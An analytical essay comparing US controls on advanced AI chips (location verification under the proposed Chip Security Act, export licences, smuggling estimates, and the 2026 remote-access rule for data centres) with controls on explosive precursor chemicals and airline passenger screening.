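The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March 2026 lets the Commerce Department choose the method, and either pings or regular audits at the customer's site would qualify. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the main provisions and criticises their pace. She says she has no legal experience, but the passages she quotes support her account of the deadlines. Commerce would have a year from enactment to require the first checks, compared with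 180 days in the original bill. It could then take two years to assess stronger mechanisms and up to two more to require them. The committee's version uses "may" for that requirement where the earlier draft used "shall", so stronger checks might not arrive until four years after the Act, if they arrive at all.

Rehman also complains that the bill calls for "periodic" audits without requiring them to be random or at short notice. A customer who knows the date can prepare for the visit. She points out that nuclear inspectors use unannounced visits alongside scheduled ones.

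Chip companies opposed the bill. Transformer reports that in July 2025 two trade bodies, the Semiconductor Industry Association and TechNet, called the tracking requirements "burdensome" and asked for a full review of technical feasibility before any legislation. Nvidia and other companies in an industry group also argued that tracking was untested and perhaps impossible. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* similarly argued that real-time tracking would need infrastructure and international cooperation that do not exist.

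Supporters reply that the technology already exists in rough form. CNAS (2025), a report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, recommended that chip designers add software that would let owners prove a chip is not in China. James Petrie, a security specialist at the Future of Life Institute, told Transformer that Nvidia's own documents show its processors already contain the necessary encryption key. IAPS thought a rollout might take as little as six months.

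The demonstration on H100 chips shows that location checks are possible, but it is weaker evidence that they would work against smugglers. The people running it wanted it to succeed, and smugglers would have every reason to interfere. Interference was less of a problem for the marking treaty, because the factory added the agent before the explosive reached anyone who might want to hide it. The case for the Act rests more on the argument that even an imperfect check would be an improvement. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, said in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that the Bureau has no reliable way to know where chips end up after their first export.

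Customers abroad may also distrust a chip that reports its location. TRT World reported that China's cybersecurity regulator had questioned Nvidia about whether location features could act as back doors, which Nvidia denies. If other buyers share that worry, some may turn to Chinese suppliers. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign group's defence of the bill, responds that the text forbids kill switches. But the clause it quotes only prevents the Act from being read as requiring a mechanism that hinders the chip's working. It does not ban such mechanisms.

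Avellar stresses that methods such as location checks detect violations, which officials must still investigate and punish. More alerts will not help much if officials lack the time to follow them up. By her account, the Bureau was struggling in July 2026 with a small budget and outdated technology, though the administration had asked Congress for $450 million for it in 2027.

### Nvidia's tracking software

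Nvidia had meanwhile built its own tracking system, introduced in 2025 as optional software that data-centre operators could install to monitor their chips. According to TRT World, an Nvidia official said the software could estimate location from communication delays with Nvidia's servers, as a ping check does. Nvidia now calls the product Fleet Intelligence.

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require some specialist AI cloud providers outside the United States to use location-checking software. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the software verifies which chips a provider has and where they are, for audits by the Commerce Department. Nvidia also promised to check customers' sites after delivery. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that three days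 later Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told senators he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips. In 2025 he had said there was no evidence of any diversion.

The announcement makes it hard for Nvidia to repeat the "untested" objection, but the system's reach is still limited. Nvidia says it covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, which is less than a quarter of the number smuggled into China in two years, according to the estimate cited by CSET. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that the company has not disclosed any penalty for customers who refuse to comply. The requirement, as announced, also does not reach every buyer. Huang told the senators that the smuggled chips went missing further down the chain, from "our customers' customers' customer".

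A law could bind every seller of advanced chips and would be harder to drop when sales suffer. On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval negotiators needed to add the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill, according to unnamed people cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congressional leaders had not yet published the final text, and both chambers still had to pass the bill, as they have done every year for the last half century.

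According to Eastland, the Act would direct the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or an inventory monitoring mechanism. Inventory management tools were among the methods that CSET judged insufficiently secure, so the second option may let Commerce meet the wording of the law with a weak check, much as explosives makers could once comply by using a tenth of the DMNB now required.

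### Large data centres and single chips

The more chips someone gathers in one place, the easier they are to notice. The estimate of more than 25 megawatts for a cluster of 20,000 H100 chips is about 1.25 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the surrounding equipment. An electric kettle uses more than that, so nobody could find a single chip from its electricity consumption. But electricity companies and planning officials will know about the whole cluster, and analysts can often see its cooling plant in satellite images.

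Smugglers could make their chips much less visible by spreading them over many sites. At the same rate, 450,000 chips in one place would draw about 560 megawatts, which would be very hard to hide. In batches of 1,000, they would need 450 sites drawing 1.25 megawatts each, as much as many ordinary factories use. But training a leading model is much harder on scattered chips, because the chips have to exchange data constantly.

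High power use also reveals little about what is inside the building. China has many lawful data centres, and electricity readings can't distinguish a smuggled Nvidia chip from one made in China. A ping could identify the individual chip but not who was using it. Tech Policy Press gives the example of a processor in Singapore that might be running ordinary services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China.

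Small quantities of explosives were the main danger, as at Lockerbie, so detection had to work on amounts a passenger could carry. One AI chip cannot train a leading model, so officials who want to watch the largest training projects can tolerate missing many single chips. However, the few dozen chips needed to run a finished model would draw only about 50 kilowatts, which an ordinary office building could supply, and a copied file of model weights gives off no signal.

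## Sales controls: precursor chemicals and the export licensing of chips

Markers and location checks help officials find goods after someone has obtained them. A sales control applies earlier, when a buyer places an order. Governments can refuse some buyers, require others to have a licence, and make sellers keep records or report suspicious customers. The European Union does all of these things with precursor chemicals, while the United States relies mainly on export licences to control AI chips.

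### The cost of a ban

The world produces roughly 20 million tonnes of ammonium nitrate a year, and nearly all of it goes to farms, mines and quarries. Other precursors are used to bleach hair or keep swimming pools clean. The National Academies note that anyone can lawfully buy such chemicals online or from hardware, drug and garden supply shops. Most shopkeepers who stock them will never sell to a bomb-maker.

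An outright ban is therefore expensive. Every lawful user must find an alternative, which is often more expensive or less effective, while a bomb-maker needs to buy only once and may have several other chemicals to choose from. American agencies often weigh such costs with a break-even calculation. If a ban cost lawful users $50 million a year and a major attack would cost $1 billion, the ban would break even by preventing one attack every 20 years.

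The break-even calculation shows how many attacks a rule must prevent to justify its cost, but not whether it would prevent any. If bomb-makers switch to other chemicals, lawful users pay the $50 million and no attack is prevented. The National Academies urged the Department of Homeland Security to go beyond break-even analysis when comparing restrictions.

### The European rules

From 2014 the European Union banned sales of listed precursors to the general public, except where a member state allowed them through licences or a register. *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* replaced those rules and has applied since 1 February 2021.

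The Regulation sorts chemicals into two lists. Members of the public may not buy, import, possess or use chemicals on the restricted list above set concentrations, so weak household products remain on sale. Anyone may buy chemicals on the other list, but sellers must report suspicious orders for chemicals on either list.

A member state may still license private individuals to buy some restricted chemicals. Before granting a licence, officials must consider why the applicant needs the chemical, whether a weaker product would do, how the applicant will store it, and whether he or she has a criminal record. A licence lasts three years at most. At each sale, the seller checks the holder's identity and writes the amount on the licence, so the next seller can see what the holder has already bought.

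Businesses and farmers don't need a licence. Instead, the seller must ask for proof of identity, the name and address of the business, and the intended use, and keep the answers for 18 months in case the police need them. A shop assistant therefore has to judge whether a customer really is a farmer, which is the check that failed before the Oslo bombing. Buyers who lie now have to give a name and an explanation, which stay on record, but the seller has few ways to verify them.

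Sellers must also report suspicious transactions within 24 hours, along with significant thefts and disappearances. A customer's failure to explain what the chemical is for would be one reason to report. Online marketplaces have the same duty. Wholesalers must tell the shops they supply which products the rules cover, since a retailer may not know that a cleaning product is a precursor.

The evidence that these rules work is thin. The European Union said in 2019 that the amount of precursors on sale to consumers had fallen since the first rules. The National Academies reported the same drop and found that the authorities had become better able to investigate suspicious incidents. They called this evidence preliminary and noted some harm to industry and users. The drop is unsurprising because the rules banned many sales to the public, and it doesn't show that fewer attackers obtained precursors.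 The improvement in investigations is better evidence that the rules are useful.

### Two American programmes

The United States has no equivalent national law on retail sales. The ammonium nitrate programme of 2008 would have come closest, but the Department of Homeland Security never completed it. The programme would have required buyers and sellers along the whole supply chain to register, and it would have set conditions for each transaction. The National Academies doubted that it would achieve much even if it were running, because it covered only one chemical and bombers had changed materials before.

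A separate American programme, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, protected large stores of chemicals. From 2007 it required high-risk sites to write security plans and check their staff against the government's terrorist watchlist. HS Today's *CFATS Expiration*, written from inside the agency that ran the programme, says officials screened more than 40,000 facilities and judged 3,200 of them high-risk. Officials made about 160 inspections a month, and they found a security gap in more than a third of them.

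The programme's legal authority expired in July 2023. The House of Representatives had voted 409 to 1 to renew it, according to Axios' *Chemical industry scrambles amid lapse of anti-terrorism program* (2023), but Senator Rand Paul blocked a quick vote in the Senate. He argued that every company already has an incentive to protect hazardous chemicals, and offered to let the bill through if the Senate added his measure against duplicate federal programmes. The chemical industry had to pay for much of the security but wanted the programme back, partly because only the government can check names against the watchlist.

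HS Today estimated that about 41,000 people had gained access to dangerous chemicals without that check in the first months after the lapse. That is about 137 days of checks at the programme's old rate of 300 names a day. Almost all of them were presumably harmless.

Congress has not renewed the programme, which CBRNE Central's *Chemical Plant Security Program Remains Lapsed Three Years After Single Senate Objection* attributes mainly to that one objection. GAO, which audits the government for Congress, reported in *Chemical Security* (September 2026) that company owners and officials considered the loss of watchlist checks their most serious problem since the lapse. The agency's staff for the chemical sector fell from 214 in fiscal year 2024 to 52 in fiscal year 2025. GAO recommended a voluntary way to check companies' staff, but the Department of Homeland Security rejected this.

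American officials inspected large stocks of chemicals and would never have noticed a person buying a small amount from a shop. The European rules concentrate on that person. A country could reasonably want both kinds of control, but the United States has had neither since July 2023.

### How the National Academies ranked the chemicals

A government has to decide which chemicals to cover before it chooses a control. A National Academies study released in late 2017 ranked 28 precursors by three equally weighted criteria: whether the chemical could be used in both vehicle bombs and bombs that a person carries, whether bombers had used it before, and whether it could make the main charge without another specific chemical.

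Group A, the top group, contained ten chemicals, including ammonium nitrate and hydrogen peroxide. Nine met all three criteria. The committee added the tenth, a fertiliser with no record of use in bombs in its commercial form, because bombers in Iraq had used similar material and it expected the fertiliser to become a threat. Ten more chemicals met two criteria and eight met one.

The ranking measures how dangerous a chemical could be to the public, but not how many people need it or how much a restriction would burden them, so a high rank isn't enough to justify a ban. The criterion about past use also makes the list slow to react, since a chemical rises in rank after someone has used it in an attack. The committee recognised this danger, made the exception for the fertiliser and told policymakers to revise the list as threats changed.

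The committee then compared four ways of controlling sales to private buyers:

- a ban on certain products or strengths
- a licence, possibly with a background check and proof of need
- a register, in which buyers show identification and sign for each purchase
- existing controls plus staff training, outreach to shops, and reporting of suspicious behaviour

The committee found that no option was at least as good as the others on every count. A ban might keep more chemicals from attackers, but it would cost more in lost sales and give attackers more reason to switch to alternatives. A register costs buyers less but stops fewer of them. The committee's comparison was qualitative, and it thought any decision to regulate would need a more detailed analysis.

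Its clearest finding was that federal controls covered imports, manufacture, storage and bulk transport, but officials could see very little of what happened in shops and even less online. All ten Group A chemicals were sold online. An online seller never meets the customer, may not know what the chemical is for, and cannot see what the same person has bought elsewhere. Manufacturers often lost track of their product too. No producer of ammonium nitrate sold it to the makers of certain target-shooting kits, yet kits containing it were on sale.

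### How export licences work for chips

An export licence is a government's permission to send particular goods to a particular buyer. The US Bureau of Industry and Security decides whether to grant one for an advanced AI chip. For most sales to China it has applied a presumption of denial, under which officials refuse unless the applicant makes an unusually strong case. Sales to many other countries have needed no licence, or one that was fairly easy to get.

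Export licensing depends on knowing where a chip is going, which is difficult because chip designers often don't sell to the company that will use the chip. As Feldgoise of CSET told Tavenner, a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and every sale is an opportunity for diversion, in which lawfully sold goods are passed on to a buyer or country not allowed to have them. Most of the chips are also made outside the United States, where American police cannot easily intervene.

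A smuggler can order chips through a buyer in a country that faces few restrictions, then send them on to China. Licensing officials will have examined the first buyer at most, and may know nothing about the next.

### How many chips smugglers have moved

The estimate of more than 450,000 chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025 probably comes from *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI. CSET quoted the estimate without naming its author, but Epoch AI gives a similar median of 466,000 chips for those two years, with a 90% range of 211,000 to 1,086,000.

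Epoch AI arrived at its figure in two ways. It first used indictments and news investigations to count chips known or alleged to have left the lawful supply chain. The count came to about 157,000 chips, with as much computing power as about 282,000 H100s because many were newer models. Epoch AI discounted this total for false or exaggerated allegations and for chips that may never have reached China, then scaled it up to account for undiscovered smuggling.

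The estimate of total smuggling depends heavily on the share assumed to have been discovered. Epoch AI's central guess was about a quarter, based partly on evidence about tax evasion and corporate fraud, with a range of 10% to 80%. If investigators had confirmed 100,000 smuggled chips, a share of a quarter would imply a total of 100,000 ÷ 0.25 = 400,000, while 10% would imply a million and 80% would imply 125,000.

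In the other method, Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each might sell in a year, then allowed for chips that bypass those sellers. For example, 75 sellers moving 1,600 chips each would handle 120,000 chips a year. If 82% of smuggled chips pass through sellers, Epoch AI's central figure, about 146,000 would have entered the country.

The diversion-based method gave a median estimate of computing power equal to 530,000 H100s, and the market method gave 700,000. Epoch AI combined them into an estimate of 660,000, roughly a third of all the AI computing power in China. The similar results from two different kinds of evidence are reassuring, although both ranges are so wide that they would probably have overlapped anyway.

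Other estimates are similar. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) gave a median of 140,000 smuggled chips for 2024 alone, within a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk built directly on that work to cover 2025, and Epoch AI borrowed part of its market method from CNAS, so the three estimates are closer to one line of research than to independent confirmations.

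Two of the documented cases, involving the server maker Super Micro and the Singapore firm Megaspeed, account for about nine-tenths of the computing power in Epoch AI's list. The Megaspeed figure is the difference between the 136,000 or more chips the firm imported and the roughly 86,000 Nvidia counted at its sites. Nvidia says it has found no proof of smuggling. If the 50,000 unexplained chips prove to be held lawfully, the list's total computing power would fall by about two-fifths.

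### The Super Micro case

In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people connected with Super Micro with conspiring to send servers containing Nvidia chips to China without licences. Two had worked for the company, one of them a co-founder, and the third was a contractor. Prosecutors valued the servers involved at $2.5 billion and said the scheme began around October 2023, when Washington tightened its chip controls.

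On 8 October 2026 the contractor, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports that the indictment described him as a broker and "fixer" who helped hide the scheme and lied to a Commerce Department officer. The officer had come to inspect servers that were already in China. *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the co-founder, Wally Liaw, denies the charges. Prosecutors did not charge Super Micro itself.

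The $2.5 billion is the value of the servers that went to a front company, and it may overstate what reached China. Epoch AI notes that the indictment claims $510 million of servers arrived there in April and May 2025. It infers from other passages that at least half of the total did, so it used a range of $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion.

According to the indictment, the front company could neither store nor use the quantity of servers it was buying. European chemical sellers have to report warning signs such as an order far beyond a customer's needs. The Bureau eventually put a hold on shipments to the company, but much of the damage had probably been done by then. An early inspection to check whether the buyer had a building large enough for its orders might have stopped the scheme sooner.

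### The H200 and the January 2026 rule

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports of the Nvidia H200 and comparable or weaker chips from the United States to China or Macau. Under case-by-case review, officials consider each application on its merits and may still refuse it.

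The rule requires a chip's total processing performance, the measure of computing power in American export rules, to be below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth to be below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H100 qualifies, with a total processing performance of about 16,000, while its newer B200 is well above the processing limit. The exporter must also show that sales to China won't delay orders from American customers.

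Another condition caps shipments of a product to China and Macau at half the volume that customers in the United States have received for domestic use. If American customers had received 600,000 H200s, China and Macau could receive up to 300,000. An independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment to confirm that the chips perform as the exporter claims. The Chinese buyer must also screen anyone who rents time on the chips.

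These conditions resemble those of a precursor licence, but their purpose is different. European officials use precursor licences to separate harmless hobbyists from possible attackers. The H200 rule allows sales to the country whose progress the chip controls are intended to slow, and relies on the performance limits and the cap to restrict how much that country gains. It screens out some military buyers, but it mainly rations the chips.

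Tang and Tran (2026) argue in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a paper from the Institute for Security and Technology, that H200 sales help Chinese companies train leading models in the short term. One stated aim of the policy was to keep Chinese customers dependent on American designs, but Tang and Tran argue that the sales do not seem to have weakened China's effort to make its own chips.

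A supporter could answer that lawful sales reduce smuggling, and there is some evidence for this from the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to comply with earlier rules. Washington began to require a licence for it in April 2025, and the Financial Times reported that smugglers moved more than $1 billion of AI chips over about the next three months. Epoch AI says demand for smuggled chips appeared to fall after Washington lifted the restriction in July, although China then limited H20 imports itself. This is limited evidence because it comes from one episode over a few months, and the most sought-after smuggled chip at the time was the B200, which the January rule does not cover.

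### Licences for Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries

The January rule eased sales to China, but in November 2026 the Bureau tightened controls on sales elsewhere. It now requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where it considers the risk of diversion unacceptable. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), a law firm's summary, says the Commerce Secretary can add more countries.

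A company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States doesn't need the new licence, provided the exporter reports its shipments every month. Most American cloud companies can therefore keep expanding in Singapore and Malaysia, while local competitors have to wait for a licence. The European rules for precursors make a similar exception for people who buy chemicals for their work. Such exceptions give dishonest buyers a reason to pose as someone who qualifies, though the monthly reports at least give officials something to check.

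The November rule also formally cancelled the AI Diffusion Rule, a much broader plan that the previous administration issued in January 2025 and the Bureau suspended that May. The AI Diffusion Rule sorted the world's countries into tiers with different licensing conditions. A rule that names five countries burdens trade far less, but smugglers can move their front companies to a sixth. The National Academies saw the same weakness in a rule about ammonium nitrate alone. The Secretary can add countries, but that will help only if officials notice quickly when smugglers move.

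Licensing also takes staff. CSET's *Trump's AI Chip Export Push Stymied by Bureaucratic Bottleneck* (2026), a notice about a Bloomberg article, mentions staff shortages and licensing delays at the Bureau in April. The new requirement added to the Bureau's work seven months later.

### Why chips are easier to license, and why smugglers persist

The two sets of sales controls use similar tools, but in different proportions.

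| Tool | Precursor chemicals in the EU | AI chips under US rules |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Private buyers of stronger products on the restricted list | Most sales of the best chips to China |
| Licence | Some private buyers, where a member state allows it | H200-class chips for China; advanced chips for five diversion-risk countries |
| Records | Seller keeps a business buyer's identity and stated use for 18 months | Monthly reports on US-owned buyers in those five countries |
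| Suspicious sales | Seller must report within 24 hours | Bureau relies on tips, voluntary disclosures and its own checks |

Chips are easier to license than chemicals partly because they are expensive and any important order is large. One smuggler arranged a sale of 2,400 H100s in servers for $120 million, or $50,000 per chip, and a seller has good reason to look closely at a customer spending that much. Nvidia required an on-site inspection of that order because of its size, though Epoch AI says Nvidia's staff wanted to check that the equipment was properly installed. Epoch AI still counts the chips as smuggled.

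Servers also carry serial numbers, so an inspector can compare the machines in a building with the seller's records, which is not possible with bags of fertiliser. But the check depends on the quality of the inspection. In *Written Testimony* to a House committee, Allen cited reporting that smugglers had learned to deceive inspectors who relied on serial numbers.

Chip controls also have the advantage that smuggling networks make repeated shipments. A bomb-maker may buy his materials once, and if the police discover the purchase after the attack, the control has failed. Investigators who discover a smuggling network late can still stop its future shipments and learn about earlier ones from its records. Feldgoise told Tavenner that enforcement aims to detect and disrupt large smuggling rings, because preventing all smuggling would be impossible.

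High resale prices also make smuggling harder to control. Epoch AI suggests that smuggled chips may sell in China for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. Ignoring other costs, a smuggler who pays $50 million per shipment and resells at $100 million breaks even over many shipments if officials seize half of them, because he then buys two shipments for every one he sells. If he can resell at only $75 million, he breaks even when they seize a third. Officials would therefore have to stop between a third and a half of all shipments to make smuggling unprofitable through seizures alone. Epoch AI's central guess is that only about a quarter of smuggling has ever been discovered, much of it after the chips had gone.

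Chip export controls have to rely on fines and prison sentences to deter smugglers where enforcement falls short. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) calculated in 2025 that smugglers had probably made about $140 million in profit from three reported cases, while the Bureau of Industry and Security had about $55 million a year for export enforcement. CNAS also thought that several of the 2024 cases could each have led to penalties of more than $200 million, so a larger enforcement budget might pay for itself.

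CNAS proposed two measures that would bring chip sales closer to the European system for precursors. Companies would have to notify the Bureau whenever a controlled chip crossed a border or changed owners, giving officials a record of each resale. Congress would also create rewards for people who report violations, like those offered by the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets. Tips to the Commission's programme have led to at least $7 billion in penalties since 2011. Rewards are likely to work better for chips than for chemicals, because a smuggling network needs brokers, warehouse staff and accountants, any of whom could report it.

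## Screening users: airline passengers and customers of cloud computing

Sales controls affect only buyers, but hijackers don't need to buy an aircraft, and a company can train an AI model on chips that someone else owns. Governments therefore rely on airlines and airports to screen passengers, and on data centre owners to screen customers.

### The airport checkpoint

US airlines send each passenger's full name, date of birth and sex to the TSA before departure. The agency's Secure Flight programme compares these details with the government's terrorist watch lists. The TSA can then clear the passenger, order a closer search or forbid the airline to issue a boarding pass. At the airport, an officer checks the traveller's identity, and staff use scanners to search the traveller and cabin bags. Every passenger goes through these checks, and officials can turn anyone away before take-off.

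Other governments ask airlines for similar data. Advance passenger information is roughly what appears in a passport, and the airline sends it around check-in. A passenger name record contains the booking details, including the itinerary, contact details and means of payment. In 2017 the UN Security Council required all member states to develop the means to collect and analyse these booking records, which can reveal links between travellers who are not on any watchlist.

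Airlines now carry about 5 billion passengers a year, according to their trade association, IATA. The TSA screened 904 million people in 2024 and found 6,678 guns at its checkpoints, or one for every 135,000 people. Almost none of the people carrying them can have been planning a hijacking.

Watch-list screening sometimes stops innocent people and misses dangerous ones. In 2004 airline staff repeatedly stopped Senator Edward Kennedy because his name resembled an alias on a list. In December 2009 Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab boarded a flight to Detroit with a bomb, which failed to go off properly. His father had warned the American embassy in Nigeria about him weeks earlier, and the government had his name in a large intelligence database but had not added it to the no-fly list.

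### What screening deterred, and at what price

Universal screening was only one possible cause of the sharp fall in American hijackings in 1973, since hijackers were already failing more often. The economist William Landes tried to separate the two effects in *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking, 1961–1976* (1978). He found that hijackings fell as the chance of capture, the chance of prison and the length of the sentence each rose. Holding the chance of capture constant, he estimated that without compulsory screening there would have been between 41 and 67 hijackings from 1973 to 1976 in addition to the 11 that took place.

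Landes estimated that the programme cost an extra $194 million or so over those four years, leaving out the time passengers lost in queues. He calculated that deterring one hijacking cost between $3.24 million and $9.25 million. The higher figure implies only about 21 deterred hijackings, so it must rest on a more cautious estimate than his 41. The programme would break even only if the loss to each passenger on a hijacked aircraft were worth between about $77,000 and $219,000 in the dollars of the time.

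Landes thought the costs looked enormous. Yet American airlines carried a little over 800 million passengers in those years, so the extra cost was less than 25 cents a journey. Whether that was worth paying depends mostly on how much harm the average prevented hijacking would have done. In the period Landes studied, most hijackings ended with the passengers unharmed, and a calculation that allowed for an attack like those of September 2001 would favour screening far more.

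His estimates also depend on a statistical model of a short period in which many things changed at once. They cover only the United States, so they would miss any hijackings that moved to other countries. Still, few security measures have a comparable study, and the European precursor rules and the chip controls have none.

### Why nearly every alarm is false

Screening is much better at deterring attackers than at identifying them, because attackers are so rare. When the share of attackers among the people screened (the base rate) is very low, even an excellent test produces mostly false alarms.

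The following figures are invented to show the arithmetic. Suppose people make 5 billion journeys in a year and 50 of the travellers are attackers. The test catches 99 per cent of attackers and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else. Then

true alerts = 50 × 0.99 = 49.5, or about 50

false alerts = 5,000,000,000 × 0.001 = 5,000,000.

About one alert in 100,000 identifies a real attacker. For half the alerts to be correct, the test would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 100 million, which is far lower than any machine or list achieves.

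Airports can tolerate such odds because most of their alerts can be resolved quickly. If a second search takes ten minutes, 5 million of them take about 833,000 hours, a year's work for roughly 400 people worldwide. A second test as accurate as the first, with unrelated errors, would leave about 5,000 false alerts and 49 true ones. A third would leave about five false alerts. The errors of real tests tend to be related, so the gain would be smaller, but it still makes sense to check again before acting.

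The same 5 million false alerts would be intolerable if each one meant a ban from flying. False alerts from a watch list are harder to clear than those from a metal detector, because a traveller can empty his pockets but cannot easily prove that he isn't dangerous.

An alert is also useless without a sensible response. On 11 September 2001, a computer system that airlines used to identify risky passengers selected several of the hijackers. According to the US government's 9/11 Commission, the only result was closer attention to their checked bags. The rules then also allowed short knives in the cabin.

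### Renting chips across a border

For years American export law barely covered remote users of computers. According to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security advised in January 2009 that supplying computing power over a network was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014. Customers of such a service receive results, but the hardware and software stay in place.

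This mattered little until the United States stopped selling its best AI chips to China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), a commentary by export lawyers, reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became top chip importers, and that data centres there rented computing power to Chinese companies that could not lawfully buy the chips. Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech* reports that Megaspeed, the Singapore firm under investigation for smuggling, also served Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia, including some in Malaysia.

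The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the rule that tightened the duties of chip fabricators and added licences for five countries, also covers the renting of chips, which is its largest innovation. Since the rule took effect on 19 November 2026, anyone who exports advanced chips, or passes them on abroad, has needed a licence if they know that the chips are going to a data centre that gives certain foreign companies access to more than 12 million TPP. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in one of 22 countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran.

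TPP multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16 = 15,832. The threshold is therefore

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = about 758 H100s.

It takes fewer of the newer chips to reach the threshold. According to an estimate in the National Law Review, 334 of Nvidia's B200s would exceed it, as would 223 of the later B300s.

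WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the threshold notably low. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer receive more than twice as much without a licence. A rough calculation supports WilmerHale's view. Running for 90 days at 40 per cent of their peak speed, 758 H100s would perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about nine times as many to train GPT-4, released in 2023. A cluster at the threshold could not train a leading model in a reasonable time, but it could run a finished one for a great many users or train a smaller one.

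### Whom the data centre has to check

The total covers every company from the listed countries that a data centre serves, so small customers count towards it. A hundred Chinese firms renting eight H100s each would together use 800 chips, exceeding the limit. Separate sites count as one if a network lets them share work, and Holland & Knight note that a digital link is enough. Without that provision, an operator could have avoided the limit by serving the same customers from several smaller buildings.

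Establishing who owns a customer is the difficult part of screening. A chip seller has to collect the data centre's checks on its customers and be able to show them to the Bureau. Those checks must cover whether anyone in a listed country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer, which goes further than asking where the customer is registered. The seller therefore has to find out about companies it doesn't deal with.

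The duty also extends to work done on somebody's behalf. According to Holland & Knight, if a customer from an unlisted country rents the chips to train models for a Chinese company, the Bureau treats the chips as serving the Chinese company. Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) lists the questions this raises for a data centre, including who really benefits from the computing and whether an acceptable use has changed since installation. An airline's check is simpler because the passenger at the gate is the person who will board.

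Some data centres will decline to answer or won't be able to. The Bureau treats that as a red flag, and unless the seller can clear it up, the law presumes that the seller knew of the forbidden use. The seller must then get a licence or give up the sale, so sellers have a reason to press for answers. Similarly, a traveller who refuses an airport search does not fly, and nobody has to prove that he was carrying anything.

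If a data centre begins to serve listed companies above the threshold after the chips are delivered, its owner or operator needs a licence, even if it had no part in importing them. WilmerHale point out that American-owned data centres abroad get no exemption. Operators that were already serving such customers must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after the effective date, or face restrictions on future exports. Officials decide each application on its merits.

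The Bureau exempts commercial recommender systems, the programs that choose which products an online shop displays or which videos a social media company suggests. It reasons that they do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption applies only if the data centre supplies the computing power for that purpose alone and someone files a report with the Bureau. It does not cover systems that generate new content.

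The exemption spares a large and mostly harmless business, but it depends on knowing what a customer does with the chips, because the same processors can rank videos one day and train a language model the next.

The rule uses "Super Intelligence" and "SI" where the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) used "artificial intelligence" and "AI". A footnote attributes the change to an executive order, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*. The new wording doesn't affect which chips the Bureau controls, and a "super intelligence" chip need not be connected to a system more intelligent than people.

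### Objections to the rule

The first dispute is over whether the Bureau had the power to make the rule. It had long advised that renting out computing power was outside its regulations, and it had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have given it authority over such services. The House of Representatives passed the bill, but it has not become law. WilmerHale conclude that the Bureau's authority for parts of the rule is unclear. The Bureau could reply that it is regulating chips, as it always has, and only attaching a condition to their use. That argument is strongest when somebody is about to export a chip and weakest when a foreign operator takes on a new customer for chips it has already installed.

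The Bureau also claims that a 2023 rule already covered some of this renting. That rule required a licence to export chips "for an entity" with its headquarters in a listed country. The Bureau now says this always included any such entity that remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing power, and it advises companies that broke the rule to report themselves. Morrison Foerster call the Bureau's statements about past deployments contestable. Companies that relied on the older advice have a reasonable complaint, and the threat of enforcement may discourage them from volunteering what they know.

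Holland & Knight expect compliance to be a significant burden for chip designers, exporters, data centres and cloud companies. For the largest accounts, the added cost is small. At an illustrative price of $2 an hour for each chip, a customer renting 758 H100s all year would pay about $13 million, and a $50,000 investigation of its owners would add less than half a per cent. But because small customers count towards the total, a data centre may have to look into hundreds of accounts that each bring in little money. *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026), published by a Washington think tank a week before the rule came out, warned that Commerce was stressing enforcement while engaging less with industry, and proposed steps to keep compliance manageable.

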